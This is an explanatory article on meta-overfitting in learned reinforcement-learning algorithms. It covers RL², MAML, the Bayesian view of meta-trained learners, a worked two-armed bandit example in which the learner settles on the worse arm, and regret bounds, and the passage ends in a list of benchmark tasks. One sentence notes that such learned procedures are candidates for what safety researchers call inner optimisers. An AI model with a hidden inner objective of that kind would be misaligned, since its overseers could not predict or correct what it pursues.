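# Meta-overfitting: why learned reinforcement-learning algorithms fail outside their training tasks

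## What is a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. People usually write the agent's learning algorithm by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, they train it instead. An outer training process runs over many related problems and produces a learning algorithm, or part of one, that suits problems of that kind. The appeal is that the agent can then learn faster. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy problem in which an agent must find an unmarked goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A meta-trained agent adapts within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

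Meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training, and the algorithm it produces may work less well on problems unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call it meta-overfitting when a learning procedure has specialised so much to its training problems that it learns badly on others.

### Tasks and the two loops

Each task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a horizon *T*, which sets the length of an episode, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return *G* of an episode is the sum of its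 discounted rewards.

The simplest example is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The agent chooses among *k* arms, each of which pays out at a rate the agent can discover only by pulling it. Whenever the agent tries another arm to learn its rate, it gives up a pull of the arm that looks best so far. RL researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and it is almost the only difficulty in a bandit problem.

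Meta-RL trains on many tasks drawn from a task distribution *p*(*M*), a probability distribution over MDPs. The tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards or transitions. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of racing tracks that differ in how slippery they are. Steering and braking carry over from one track to the next, so the agent has to discover only how much grip the current track gives. Experimenters usually design the distribution by hand with a target task in mind, as Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In most experiments, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is therefore a range of numbers that the experimenter chose.

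Seen from outside, an RL algorithm is a function *f* that takes the data from a task so far and returns a policy. Meta-RL gives this function adjustable parameters θ and runs two loops. The inner loop is adaptation: *f*<sub>θ</sub> interacts with one task and changes the policy in the light of what happens. The whole stretch of interaction with one task, often several episodes long, is a lifetime. The outer loop is meta-training, which runs many lifetimes on many tasks and changes θ so that later lifetimes go better. In a formula adapted from Beck and colleagues, it maximises

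$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_H}\big[\, G(\tau_{K+1}) + \dots + G(\tau_H) \,\big]$$

where τ₁ to τ<sub>H</sub> are the *H* episodes of one lifetime, which *f*<sub>θ</sub> plays through on task *M*, and *K* is the number of opening episodes whose return does not count. A *K* above zero gives the learner some free exploration. With *K* = 0 every reward counts from the first step, so the learner must explore and earn at once. The outer expectation weights each task by its probability under *p*(*M*). A task with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum, and meta-training therefore puts no direct pressure on how *f*<sub>θ</sub> behaves there.

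### One lifetime of RL²

In November 2016 two groups published the design on which most of this literature rests. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a recurrent network, a neural network with a memory, as the inner loop. At each step such a network computes a vector of activations, its hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state. The name RL² stands for fast reinforcement learning by way of slow reinforcement learning. (The two papers differ in vocabulary: a lifetime is a "trial" for Duan and colleagues and an "episode" for Wang and colleagues.)

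A lifetime goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a task from *p*(*M*) and sets the hidden state to its starting value.
2. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the last reward. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. From this input and the old hidden state, the network computes a new hidden state and a probability for each action. The program samples an action and passes it to the environment.
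4. When an episode ends, the environment restarts but the hidden state carries over. What the network picked up in the first episode is still available in the second.
5. When the lifetime ends, the program wipes the hidden state and draws another task.

During meta-training, an ordinary, hand-written RL algorithm also adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over whole lifetimes, which is the objective above with *K* = 0. The weights are frozen after meta-training, so any improvement within a test lifetime must come from changes in the hidden state. For reward-based learning, the network must also receive the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance.

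One experiment shows how a learned algorithm divides knowledge between its weights and its hidden state. A network was trained on bandits with eleven arms and only five pulls per lifetime. One arm, the target, gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encoded the target's position, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. On the first pull, the eleventh arm has an expected reward of 0.55, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained network still pulled it once, then pulled the target for the rest of the lifetime. The eleventh arm is worth pulling first in every training task, so that knowledge is stored in the weights, and the hidden state carries only the target's position, which changes from task to task.

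On the tasks they were made for, learned algorithms perform about as well as the best hand-designed ones, at least over short lifetimes. Duan and colleagues drew the payout rate of each arm uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaged total reward over 1,000 bandits. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² earned 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal under slightly different assumptions. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index directly, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one meta-training had found, so the shortfall came from the outer loop. The pattern was the same on small random MDPs with ten states and five actions, where RL² beat every hand-designed algorithm in the comparison over 10 episodes but fell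 behind some of them over 100.

The learned algorithm can differ from the one that trained it. Wang and colleagues gave their network bandits whose payout rates drifted quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. A model fitted to the network's behaviour had a higher learning rate in the fast-changing lifetimes, although nobody had built in that adjustment. In a neuroscience task, the network was trained with a model-free algorithm, but its choices had a pattern that researchers usually interpret as planning with a model of the environment. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other possible interpretations. Still, a procedure that differs from its training algorithm and pursues reward with frozen weights is a candidate for what safety researchers call an inner optimiser.

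Any network that conditions its actions on the history of the lifetime can replace the recurrent network, and many current systems use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Hoppmann and Scholz class both kinds as black-box meta-learners because the designer imposes almost no structure on how they adapt. "Recurrent learner" is a convenient name for the whole family.

### Learners with more built in

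*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) leaves much less to training. Its method, MAML, uses a hand-designed learning rule and meta-learns only the policy's initial weights. The rule is the policy gradient, which estimates from sampled episodes how a small change in each weight would alter the expected return, then adjusts the weights to increase it. On a new task, MAML collects a few episodes with the initial weights φ₀ and takes a step φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇*J*(φ₀), where *J* is the estimated return and α the step size. In meta-training, it then collects new episodes with φ₁ and computes how to change φ₀ so that φ₁ does better, which requires differentiating through the gradient step. MAML responds more slowly than RL² because it needs whole episodes to estimate the gradient. Beck and colleagues remark that a kitchen robot of this type might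 touch a hot stove several times before it learned not to. However, MAML can keep taking gradient steps when the first few are not enough.

When the objective is learned, the agent still updates its weights by a fixed gradient-descent procedure, but meta-training supplies the loss function or the targets. LPG (Learned Policy Gradient) and MetaGenRL are the best-known examples. Beck and colleagues place both in the "many-shot" setting, where an agent's lifetime lasts hundreds of episodes or more. The aim in that setting is a general-purpose algorithm that can be used like a standard one.

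Hand-designed learners have no meta-training at all. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state, belongs here, and so does PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. For bandits the standard examples are Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from a probability distribution updated on the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw, and UCB1, which pulls the arm with the largest value of

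$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}$$

that is, the arm's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of times *T*<sub>i</sub> the agent has tried it. People wrote every part of this, and only the constant *c* is left to tune. Hand-designed does not mean free of assumptions about the tasks, though. Thompson sampling needs a prior distribution over payout rates, and Duan and colleagues gave it the true one. The difference is that somebody wrote that assumption down and can read it and change it, whereas in RL² it is spread over the weights.

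Beck and colleagues rank meta-learned methods by how much structure the designer builds into the inner loop. MAML is near the end with more structure, which favours generalisation to new tasks, and RL² is near the end with less, which favours a tight fit to the training distribution. They add that this pattern describes current methods and may not hold for all possible ones.

### Two things called meta-overfitting

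An ordinary learner overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples from the same source. In meta-learning a whole task plays the part of an example. Hoppmann and Scholz define meta-overfitting accordingly: the meta-learned knowledge makes adaptation work very well on the training tasks and does not transfer to other tasks from the same distribution. They measure the gap as

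$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}_{\text{gen}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}_{\text{gen}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{train}}_{\text{gen}}$$

where each term on the right is the generalisation error left after adaptation, summed over the held-out tasks and the training tasks respectively. In RL the number is hard to use, as they concede, because rewards in different tasks may not share a scale. The cause, at any rate, is a shortage of tasks. Meta-training sees a finite sample from *p*(*M*), and a powerful enough network can fit the sample rather than the distribution.

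A learned reinforcement-learning algorithm can overfit in two ways. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, distinguish overfitting in the model that produces the answers from overfitting in the base learner that updates the model. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) makes a similar distinction. In memorisation overfitting, the meta-learned weights already solve all the training tasks, so adaptation adds nothing. In learner overfitting, adaptation improves performance on the training tasks but fails on new ones. These papers are mostly about supervised learning, but the distinction also applies to reinforcement learning. For example, an agent trained on fifty mazes, each with its own wallpaper, could recognise the wallpaper and walk to the remembered exit without learning how to search. A bandit doesn't allow this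 shortcut, because the agent observes nothing before its first pull. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) notes that standard regularisation methods, applied at the task level, help against learner overfitting, whereas memorisation overfitting occurs only in systems with two learning loops.

Mehta and colleagues use "meta-overfitting" differently, to mean that a learner trained on too narrow a distribution of tasks adapts poorly to tasks even slightly outside it. Sampling more tasks from that distribution may not help, because it doesn't contain the missing tasks. Their experiments used MAML, so the problem is not confined to recurrent learners.

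Failure on new tasks from the training distribution is easy to confuse with failure on tasks from outside it, and the remedy depends on which one is present. Hoppmann and Scholz call only the first overfitting and class the second under out-of-distribution performance. Wang and colleagues trained their network for the basic two-armed bandit on 20,000 lifetimes, each with freshly drawn payout rates, and tested it on 300 new ones. With that many tasks from so simple a distribution, there is little room for overfitting in Hoppmann and Scholz's sense, and the network did better than both Thompson sampling and UCB. The test did not cover kinds of bandit that the distribution never produced, and most of the evidence on brittle recurrent learners concerns tasks from outside the training distribution. In both cases the learning procedure has specialised to its meta-training tasks, so it is useful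 to call both meta-overfitting, provided that one says each time whether the test tasks came from inside or outside the distribution.

### Out-of-distribution tasks and consistency

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define an out-of-distribution task as an MDP *M* for which

$$p_{\text{train}}(M) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{test}}(M) > 0.$$

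It can occur at test time and could not have occurred in meta-training. (Where tasks vary continuously, any single task has probability zero, and one has to read *p* as a density.)

Two of the distributions that Wang and colleagues used illustrate the definition. In one, the two arms are linked so that their payout rates always sum to 1, and a bad arm implies a good one. In the other, the rates are independent. For a network trained on linked arms, a bandit in which both arms pay 80% of the time is out of distribution. For a network trained on independent arms, every linked bandit is a possible task, though a rare one. A test set can therefore differ from the training set in its proportions without containing any out-of-distribution tasks. This milder shift also hurt performance. On linked arms, networks trained on independent arms did worse than those trained on linked arms because they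 had not learned to exploit the link.

The definition is also silent about distance. A goal just beyond the edge of the training region and a robot with a different number of legs both count. What one would like to know is whether a learner gets there in the end, given enough experience of the new task, and the name for that property is consistency. Xiong and colleagues take the definition from Chelsea Finn, the first author of the MAML paper. A learning algorithm *f* is consistent if, for data 𝒟 from a task 𝒯,

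$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}| \to \infty} f(\mathcal{D}, x^*) \to y^* \qquad \forall\, x^*, y^* \in \mathcal{T}.$$

In words, as the data from the task grow without limit, the algorithm's output for any input *x*\* approaches the correct output *y*\*. In RL, *f* is usually the policy, and the correct output is the action an optimal policy would take.

Researchers call MAML consistent because its inner loop is gradient descent. Meta-training chose only its starting point, and with more data it can take more steps and move further from that point. By contrast, RL²'s weights are fixed at test time, so more data can change only its hidden state, and meta-training tuned those weights for the hidden states that the training tasks produced. Xiong and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the network can encode an unfamiliar task in its hidden state, or that the fixed weights would interpret that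 encoding correctly. Even infinite data would not provide either guarantee. Consistency is a property of the procedure that runs at test time rather than of the network alone. If somebody resumed gradient training of the same weights on the new task, the combination would count as consistent.

However, calling an algorithm "consistent" guarantees less than the word suggests. Xiong and colleagues say that deep RL algorithms typically do not satisfy the definition, but they follow the convention because gradient descent tends to behave consistently in practice. Policy gradients are guaranteed to reach a local optimum at best, and Beck and colleagues note that a single step on an estimated gradient can make the policy worse. The guarantee in the limit also assumes that the data are informative. An agent that never finds a reward in the new task has no gradient to follow, however long it runs.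 An "inconsistent" algorithm only lacks a guarantee, so a recurrent learner may well solve a particular task outside its training distribution.

For these reasons, Xiong and colleagues measure what they call practical consistency, allowing the agent a large but finite amount of experience. Their consistency score takes the meta-trained agent's return on the new task after adapting, subtracts the return of an untrained network with random weights, and divides by the same difference for an agent trained on that task from scratch. A score of 1 means that the meta-trained agent does as well as the agent trained from scratch. A score of 0 means that it does no better than the untrained network, and a negative score means that it does worse.

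## How can a learner that is optimal on its training tasks fail on others?

A recurrent learner can fail on an unfamiliar task even if its meta-training went perfectly. The outer loop selects for average performance on the training tasks, and the learner that performs best treats all its observations as evidence about which training task it faces. If the task is not one of them, the learner cannot conclude that, and more data may only increase its confidence in a wrong answer.

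### The training distribution acts as a prior

The reasoning comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. In meta-training, the program draws a task but does not reveal it to the network, which receives only the history of the lifetime so far. Many tasks could have produced the same history, and the network has to respond to all of them in the same way. The best it can do is to weight each task by how often that task lies behind this history in training. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

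$$p(M \mid h) \;\propto\; p(M)\,\prod_{t} P(o_t \mid M,\, h_{<t},\, a_t)$$

Here *h* is the history, *a*<sub>t</sub> the action at step *t*, and *o*<sub>t</sub> what the network observed after it, including the reward. In Bayesian terms, the task distribution *p*(*M*) is the prior, the belief held before any evidence, and *p*(*M* | *h*) is the posterior. A learner is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return under these beliefs, including the value of what it will learn along the way. Bayes' rule is not programmed into the network, but tasks appear in training with frequency *p*(*M*) and generate data with the probabilities above, so a network that fits the average across tasks well enough has also fitted the posterior. Hoppmann and Scholz also describe meta-training as a search for the best prior for fast inner learning.

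If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, then after *n* tosses with *m* heads, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden states. The plot closely resembled the lattice that the theory predicts, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. The counts *n* and *m* are a sufficient statistic, which means they keep all the information in past tosses that helps predict future ones. But which information helps depends on the training distribution, and under a different one the order of the tosses could matter.

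In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with lifetimes of 20 steps and known Bayes-optimal solutions. Over ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare their internal computations, the researchers fitted a map from the network's hidden states to the optimal agent's states, and the mapped states produced nearly the same outputs. A map in the other direction worked less well. The researchers suspect that the networks retain information, such as the order of past tosses, that the optimal agent discards.

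The result requires that the network can represent the optimal learner and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the second condition "a very strong assumption". They also point out that the theory doesn't determine how a network handles combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training, including those that arise in lifetimes longer than the training ones. However, Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks still behaved sensibly up to 30 steps.

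Even where both conditions hold, the learner is optimal only for *p*(*M*). *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls such agents ambiguity-neutral, meaning that in a new situation they act "as if the uncertainty were known". They assign a probability to every task in training, but have no separate response for when they discover that they lack knowledge. In extreme cases, they don't need to learn at all. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training on bandits whose first arm always gives much higher rewards. The best learner for these bandits always chooses that arm, whatever rewards it receives.

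### A bandit with only two possible tasks

In a less extreme example that can be worked out in full, every training task has two arms. In half of the tasks, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and arm 2 does so on 10%. In the other half, these rates are swapped. The figures below are calculated for the ideal learner on this distribution, and a trained network may behave differently.

A payout from arm 1 is nine times as likely if arm 1 is the good arm (0.9 against 0.1), and so is a failure on arm 2. The opposite results favour arm 2 by the same factor. The learner therefore needs to remember only one integer, *k*. It starts at 0, rises by 1 after a payout from arm 1 or a failure on arm 2, and falls by 1 after a failure on arm 1 or a payout from arm 2. The odds that arm 1 is the good one are

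$$\frac{P(\text{arm 1 good} \mid h)}{P(\text{arm 2 good} \mid h)} = 9^{k}.$$

If arm 1 pays out on the first pull, the odds become 9 to 1 in its favor, and if it fails on the next pull, they return to even. Pulling either arm moves *k* by one step with the same probabilities, so both arms are equally informative. Exploring therefore gains no extra information, and the optimal policy is to pull the arm more likely to be the better one, choosing at random when *k* = 0.

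Regret is the reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm. Suppose that arm 1 is the good one. Then *k* follows a random walk that steps up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Such a walk visits 0 an average of 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25 times, counting the start. It reaches −*j* with probability (1/9)<sup>*j*</sup>, and if it gets there it makes 1.25 visits on average, so its expected time below zero is 1.25 × (1/9 + 1/81 + …) = 1.25/8. The learner pulls the wrong arm on all of those steps and on half of the steps at 0. Each wrong pull costs 0.8, so the expected regret over an endless lifetime is

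$$0.8\left(\frac{1.25}{2} + \frac{1.25}{8}\right) = 0.625.$$

That is less than one payout. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved more generally that the regret of Thompson sampling stays bounded however long it runs if the prior contains the best arm's payout rate and a minimum gap between that rate and the other arms' rates.

### The same learner on unfamiliar bandits

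In test A, arm 1 pays 60% of the time and arm 2 pays 90%, so the learner should settle on arm 2. But while *k* is positive the learner pulls arm 1, which now pays more often than it fails, so *k* tends to keep rising. While *k* is negative it pulls arm 2, and *k* tends to keep falling. Which arm the learner ends up with therefore depends on the direction in which *k* drifts away from zero.

At *k* = 0 the coin flip makes the chance of a step up (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, and the chance of a step down 0.65. A walk at +1 that rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4 ever gets back to 0 with probability 0.4/0.6, so it escapes for good with probability 1/3. From −1, where the learner pulls the better arm, the chance of escape is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 8/9. Each return to 0 starts the contest afresh, which gives

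$$P(\text{arm 1 for good}) = \frac{0.35 \times \tfrac13}{0.35 \times \tfrac13 + 0.65 \times \tfrac89} \approx 0.168.$$

In about one lifetime in six, the learner settles permanently on the worse arm, and each pull then adds 0.3 to its regret. Averaged over all lifetimes, regret grows indefinitely by about 0.05 per pull.

The learner is also extremely confident when it is wrong. On arm 1, *k* rises by 0.2 per pull on average, so after 100 pulls it is near 20 and the odds in favour of arm 1 are about 10<sup>19</sup> to 1. Yet the results look nothing like those of a training task. An arm that pays 90% of the time has less than a one in a trillion chance of failing 40 or more times in 100 pulls. The learner can't detect this mismatch from *k*, which is enough to tell the two training tasks apart but is 20 whether the arm gave 60 payouts and 40 failures or 20 payouts in a row. A trained network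 may keep more information in its hidden state, as Mikulik and colleagues found, but training on these two tasks does not reward using it.

The learner fails differently on test B. Arm 1 gives a reward 30% of the time and arm 2 only 10%, so both fail more often than they succeed. Each pull of arm 1 lowers *k* by 0.4 on average, and each pull of arm 2 raises it by 0.8. The learner therefore soon switches away from whichever arm it is pulling, and *k* stays near zero. In the long run, it pulls arm 1 twice as often as arm 2, because that is the ratio at which the rises and falls in *k* balance. It pulls the worse arm a third of the time, so its regret grows by 0.2/3, or about 0.067, per pull on average. A thousand pulls provide ample evidence that arm 1 gives rewards three times as often, but the policy doesn't use it.

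The learner has learned to test whether an arm gives a reward more than half the time. In training, this was equivalent to testing which arm was better. The two tests can give different answers when both rates are above one half, as in A, or both are below it, as in B. They still agree when the rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Although that task is also out of distribution, the learner always ends up on the better arm, and the sum used for the training tasks gives a total expected regret of only 2.5.

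### Compared with a learner that assumes less

Thompson sampling with an independent prior for each arm, every payout rate being equally likely, can represent all of these tasks. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that for arms that either pay or fail, its regret attains the best long-run rate available to an all-purpose algorithm. With two arms, that rate is

$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_2, \mu_1)}\,\ln T, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

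where *T* is the number of pulls, μ₁ the better arm's payout rate and μ₂ the other's. On test A the factor is 0.3/0.311, so regret grows like 0.96 ln *T*. The table sets these rates beside the ideal learner's regret. For tests A and B, its entries are the growth per pull times *T*, without the small loss or gain from the opening pulls.

| Payout rates | Ideal learner, *T* = 100 | Ideal learner, *T* = 1,000 | Thompson rate, *T* = 100 | Thompson rate, *T* = 1,000 |
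|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (training) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | at most 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 (test A) | 5.0 | 50 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 (test B) | 6.7 | 67 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

Over a thousand pulls of test A, Thompson sampling has much lower regret, about 7 against 50. Over a hundred pulls it has no clear advantage on either test. The logarithmic rate is also a poor guide to lifetimes that short. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives a bound for finite *T* of order ln *T*/Δ + 1/Δ³, where Δ is the gap between the arms. With a gap of 0.3 and 100 pulls, the first term is about 15 and the second, which does not depend on *T*, is about 37. The bound's constants are unspecified, so these figures don't predict the actual regret, but they show that the logarithmic term need not dominate. Duan and colleagues used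 bandit lifetimes of 10 to 500 pulls, and in that range a permanent failure to learn may barely reduce the total reward.

Lai and Robbins proved in the 1980s that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every power of *T* on all such bandits, it cannot beat the logarithmic rate on any of them. The ideal learner beats that rate on its two training tasks, where its regret stops growing at 0.625, so it must do much worse on some other bandits. Better training on the same two tasks could not remove all of these failures without giving up some of the learner's advantage on those tasks.

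The narrow prior causes these failures, and it would cause them in a hand-designed algorithm too. With the two-task prior, Thompson sampling can also lock onto the worse arm in test A. In test B, it also pulls the worse arm a third of the time, because the balance between rises and falls is the same.

### A small probability and none at all

For long lifetimes, a Bayesian learner recovers if its prior gives the true task any weight, however little. Researchers call this condition a grain of truth. Suppose that one training task in a million had been test A itself. While the learner stayed on arm 1, each pull would multiply the odds of this third possibility, against the task in which arm 1 pays 90%, by about 1.36 on average. Around 45 pulls would make up the million-to-one handicap, and the learner would move to arm 2. If the probability is zero, no number of pulls makes up for it. (This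 is again the ideal learner. A task that contributes a millionth of the training objective may leave no trace in a real network.)

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, showed that for a special class of problems, regret under a poor prior is at most of order √(*T*/*p*), where *p* is the prior probability of the true model. They also proved a matching lower bound, so this order cannot be improved. The upper bound grows as *p* shrinks and gives no guarantee at *p* = 0.

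Short lifetimes need a finer measure than a grain of truth, and Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, supply one. Let *P* be the true distribution of tasks and *P*′ the prior that the algorithm uses. Their total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the arms' average payouts never differ by more than *B*, then over *T* pulls Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

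$$2\,T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B$$

compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. The square comes from two separate effects. At each step, the wrong prior changes the choice of arm with a probability of at most 2TV on average, which adds up to 2*T* · TV over the lifetime. Once the choices have diverged, up to *T* pulls may each lose *B*. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed pairs of priors, over many more arms than there are pulls, for which the loss really does grow with the square of *T*, so the factor is not just slack in the proof.

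They describe the result as graceful degradation, which is fair for small errors in the prior. However, no algorithm can lose more than *TB* in total, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2*T*), which is half a percentage point for 100 pulls. In test A, the training distribution gives the true task no weight, so TV is 1. With *B* = 0.3, the bound is then 6,000, while the greatest possible loss is 30. TV is 1 whenever two priors have no task in common, so the bound is the same whether the new task is a slight variation on the training tasks or entirely different from them.

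The theorem is also hard to apply to an ideal meta-learner. It covers what Simchowitz and colleagues call *n*-Monte Carlo algorithms, in which a small change in the posterior changes the action probabilities by at most *n* times as much. Thompson sampling qualifies with *n* = 1. The bandit learner above does not qualify for any *n*, because it chooses at random when the odds are even but makes a definite choice as soon as they differ at all.

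Bayes' rule also gives no definite posterior for some histories. If every training arm either always or never gave a reward, an arm that gave a reward once and then failed to would be impossible under every training task, and the formula for the posterior would divide zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the posterior may then be any distribution. A trained network still produces an action in that situation, but Bayes-optimality in training doesn't constrain which one.

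A prior can also hurt performance without excluding anything. In one of their simulations, lifetimes lasted ten pulls and the six arms fell into two groups with strongly correlated payouts. Thompson sampling started from a prior that allowed every combination of payouts but treated the arms as independent. It soon fell behind versions that estimated the prior from earlier lifetimes. Among those, a version that estimated only the average payouts levelled off well below one that also learned the correlations. Giving the true payouts some probability does not help much when the learner has only ten pulls.

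### Bounds for meta-reinforcement learning

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds something slightly different: how far the average return falls between *n* training tasks drawn from a distribution *P* and test tasks drawn from another distribution *Q*. The analysis assumes independently drawn training tasks, rewards between 0 and 1, a finite horizon, and finitely many states and actions. The expected drop is at most

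$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i} I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta)}{n}}\,\right]$$

where γ is the discount factor. The mutual information *I*(θ; *M*<sub>1:*n*</sub>) measures how much the meta-learned parameters θ reveal about the particular tasks in the training sample. It corresponds to meta-overfitting in the narrow sense, on tasks from the same distribution, and its contribution shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The last term measures how much each adapted policy φ<sub>i</sub> reveals about its own task, and it remains even with unlimited training tasks. *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over training tasks of the logarithm of how much more probable *P* makes a task than *Q* does. It concerns failure outside the distribution, and sampling more tasks from *P* does nothing to reduce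 it.

Liu shows that the divergence splits into separate terms for the starting states, the transitions and the rewards, which total variation combines. The split helps when, for instance, a robot faces familiar goals on an unfamiliar surface, because only the transition term contributes.

As a guarantee for unfamiliar tasks, though, the bound has much the same weakness as the earlier one. If *P* and *Q* share no tasks, the divergence is infinite. Even a finite divergence must be below one half for the bound to be informative, since no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the test distribution is the training distribution with 10% of its probability moved to new tasks, the divergence is about 0.105, and the first term allows a drop of 46% of the maximum return. Averaging over tasks limits the drop to 10%, because nine in ten test tasks still come from the training distribution.

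Liu acknowledges that the divergence may be unbounded and offers a second theorem that avoids this problem, for the case where the test tasks are a subset of the training tasks. In that case, adding training tasks may not help unless enough of them resemble the test tasks. The theorem does not apply to tasks outside the training distribution.

A drop in return is also an imperfect measure of a failure to learn. In test B even a perfect player earns only 0.3 per pull, against 0.9 in training, so most of the drop comes from the bandit's lower rewards. However, Liu relates the bound to a more relevant quantity, the gap between the learner's return on the test tasks and the return achievable there with the best possible meta-learned parameters. That gap depends on the same generalisation error, and therefore on the same divergence.

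Liu's last bound is for a gradient-based learner that resembles MAML but adds random noise to every update in both loops. The memorisation terms now depend on step sizes and on how much the gradients vary, but the term for the divergence between training and test tasks is unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a gradient-based learner to lose less performance than a recurrent one when the tasks change.

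## How much do recurrent learners lose on unfamiliar tasks?

When the training and test distributions have no tasks in common, the theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how much performance a learner will lose, so researchers have to measure it. Xiong and colleagues did this for three meta-learning methods on simulated movement tasks. With fixed weights, the recurrent learners mostly did little better than untrained networks, and on one task they did much worse. Losses were smaller in experiments on bandits, partly because the new bandits often called for the same learning strategy as the old ones.

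### The scores and the tasks

As a formula, the consistency score is

$$c_{\text{score}} = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where each *R* is a return on the new task. A score of 1 matches training from scratch, and 0 matches an untrained network. For the return after learning, Xiong and colleagues smoothed the learning curve and took its highest point, so an agent that improved and then got worse again still gets credit for its best stretch.

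A second measure, the consistency rate, concerns speed:

$$c_{\text{rate}} = \frac{t_{\text{scratch}}}{t_{\text{adapted}}}$$

Here *t* is the number of frames, or simulation steps, that an agent needs to reach 98% of its own best return. A rate above 1 means meta-training sped up the agent's learning, and a rate below 1 means it slowed learning down. The rate is misleading without the score, because an agent that quickly converges to a low return also gets a high rate.

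There were five groups of tasks.

- In navigation, the agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to reach an unmarked goal on the edge. Its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. The edge has four sides (left, right, top and bottom). Each agent trains on goals on one side and is tested on goals on another, which gives 12 out-of-distribution pairs.
- Sparse navigation is the same, except that the reward is zero until the agent is close to the goal.
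- In cheetah velocity, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah has to run at a target speed that it must discover. There are six ranges of target speed between −3 and 3, where negative speeds mean running backwards, and therefore 30 out-of-distribution pairs.
- In the fourth group, a cheetah trained on one range of speeds has to run as far as possible in a given direction, so the reward has a different form.
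- In the last group, an agent that has learned to run forwards or backwards in the cheetah's body has to do so in the body of a four-legged "ant", or the reverse. The ant has more sensors and motors, so the researchers padded the cheetah's observations with zeros and gave it extra actions that did nothing.

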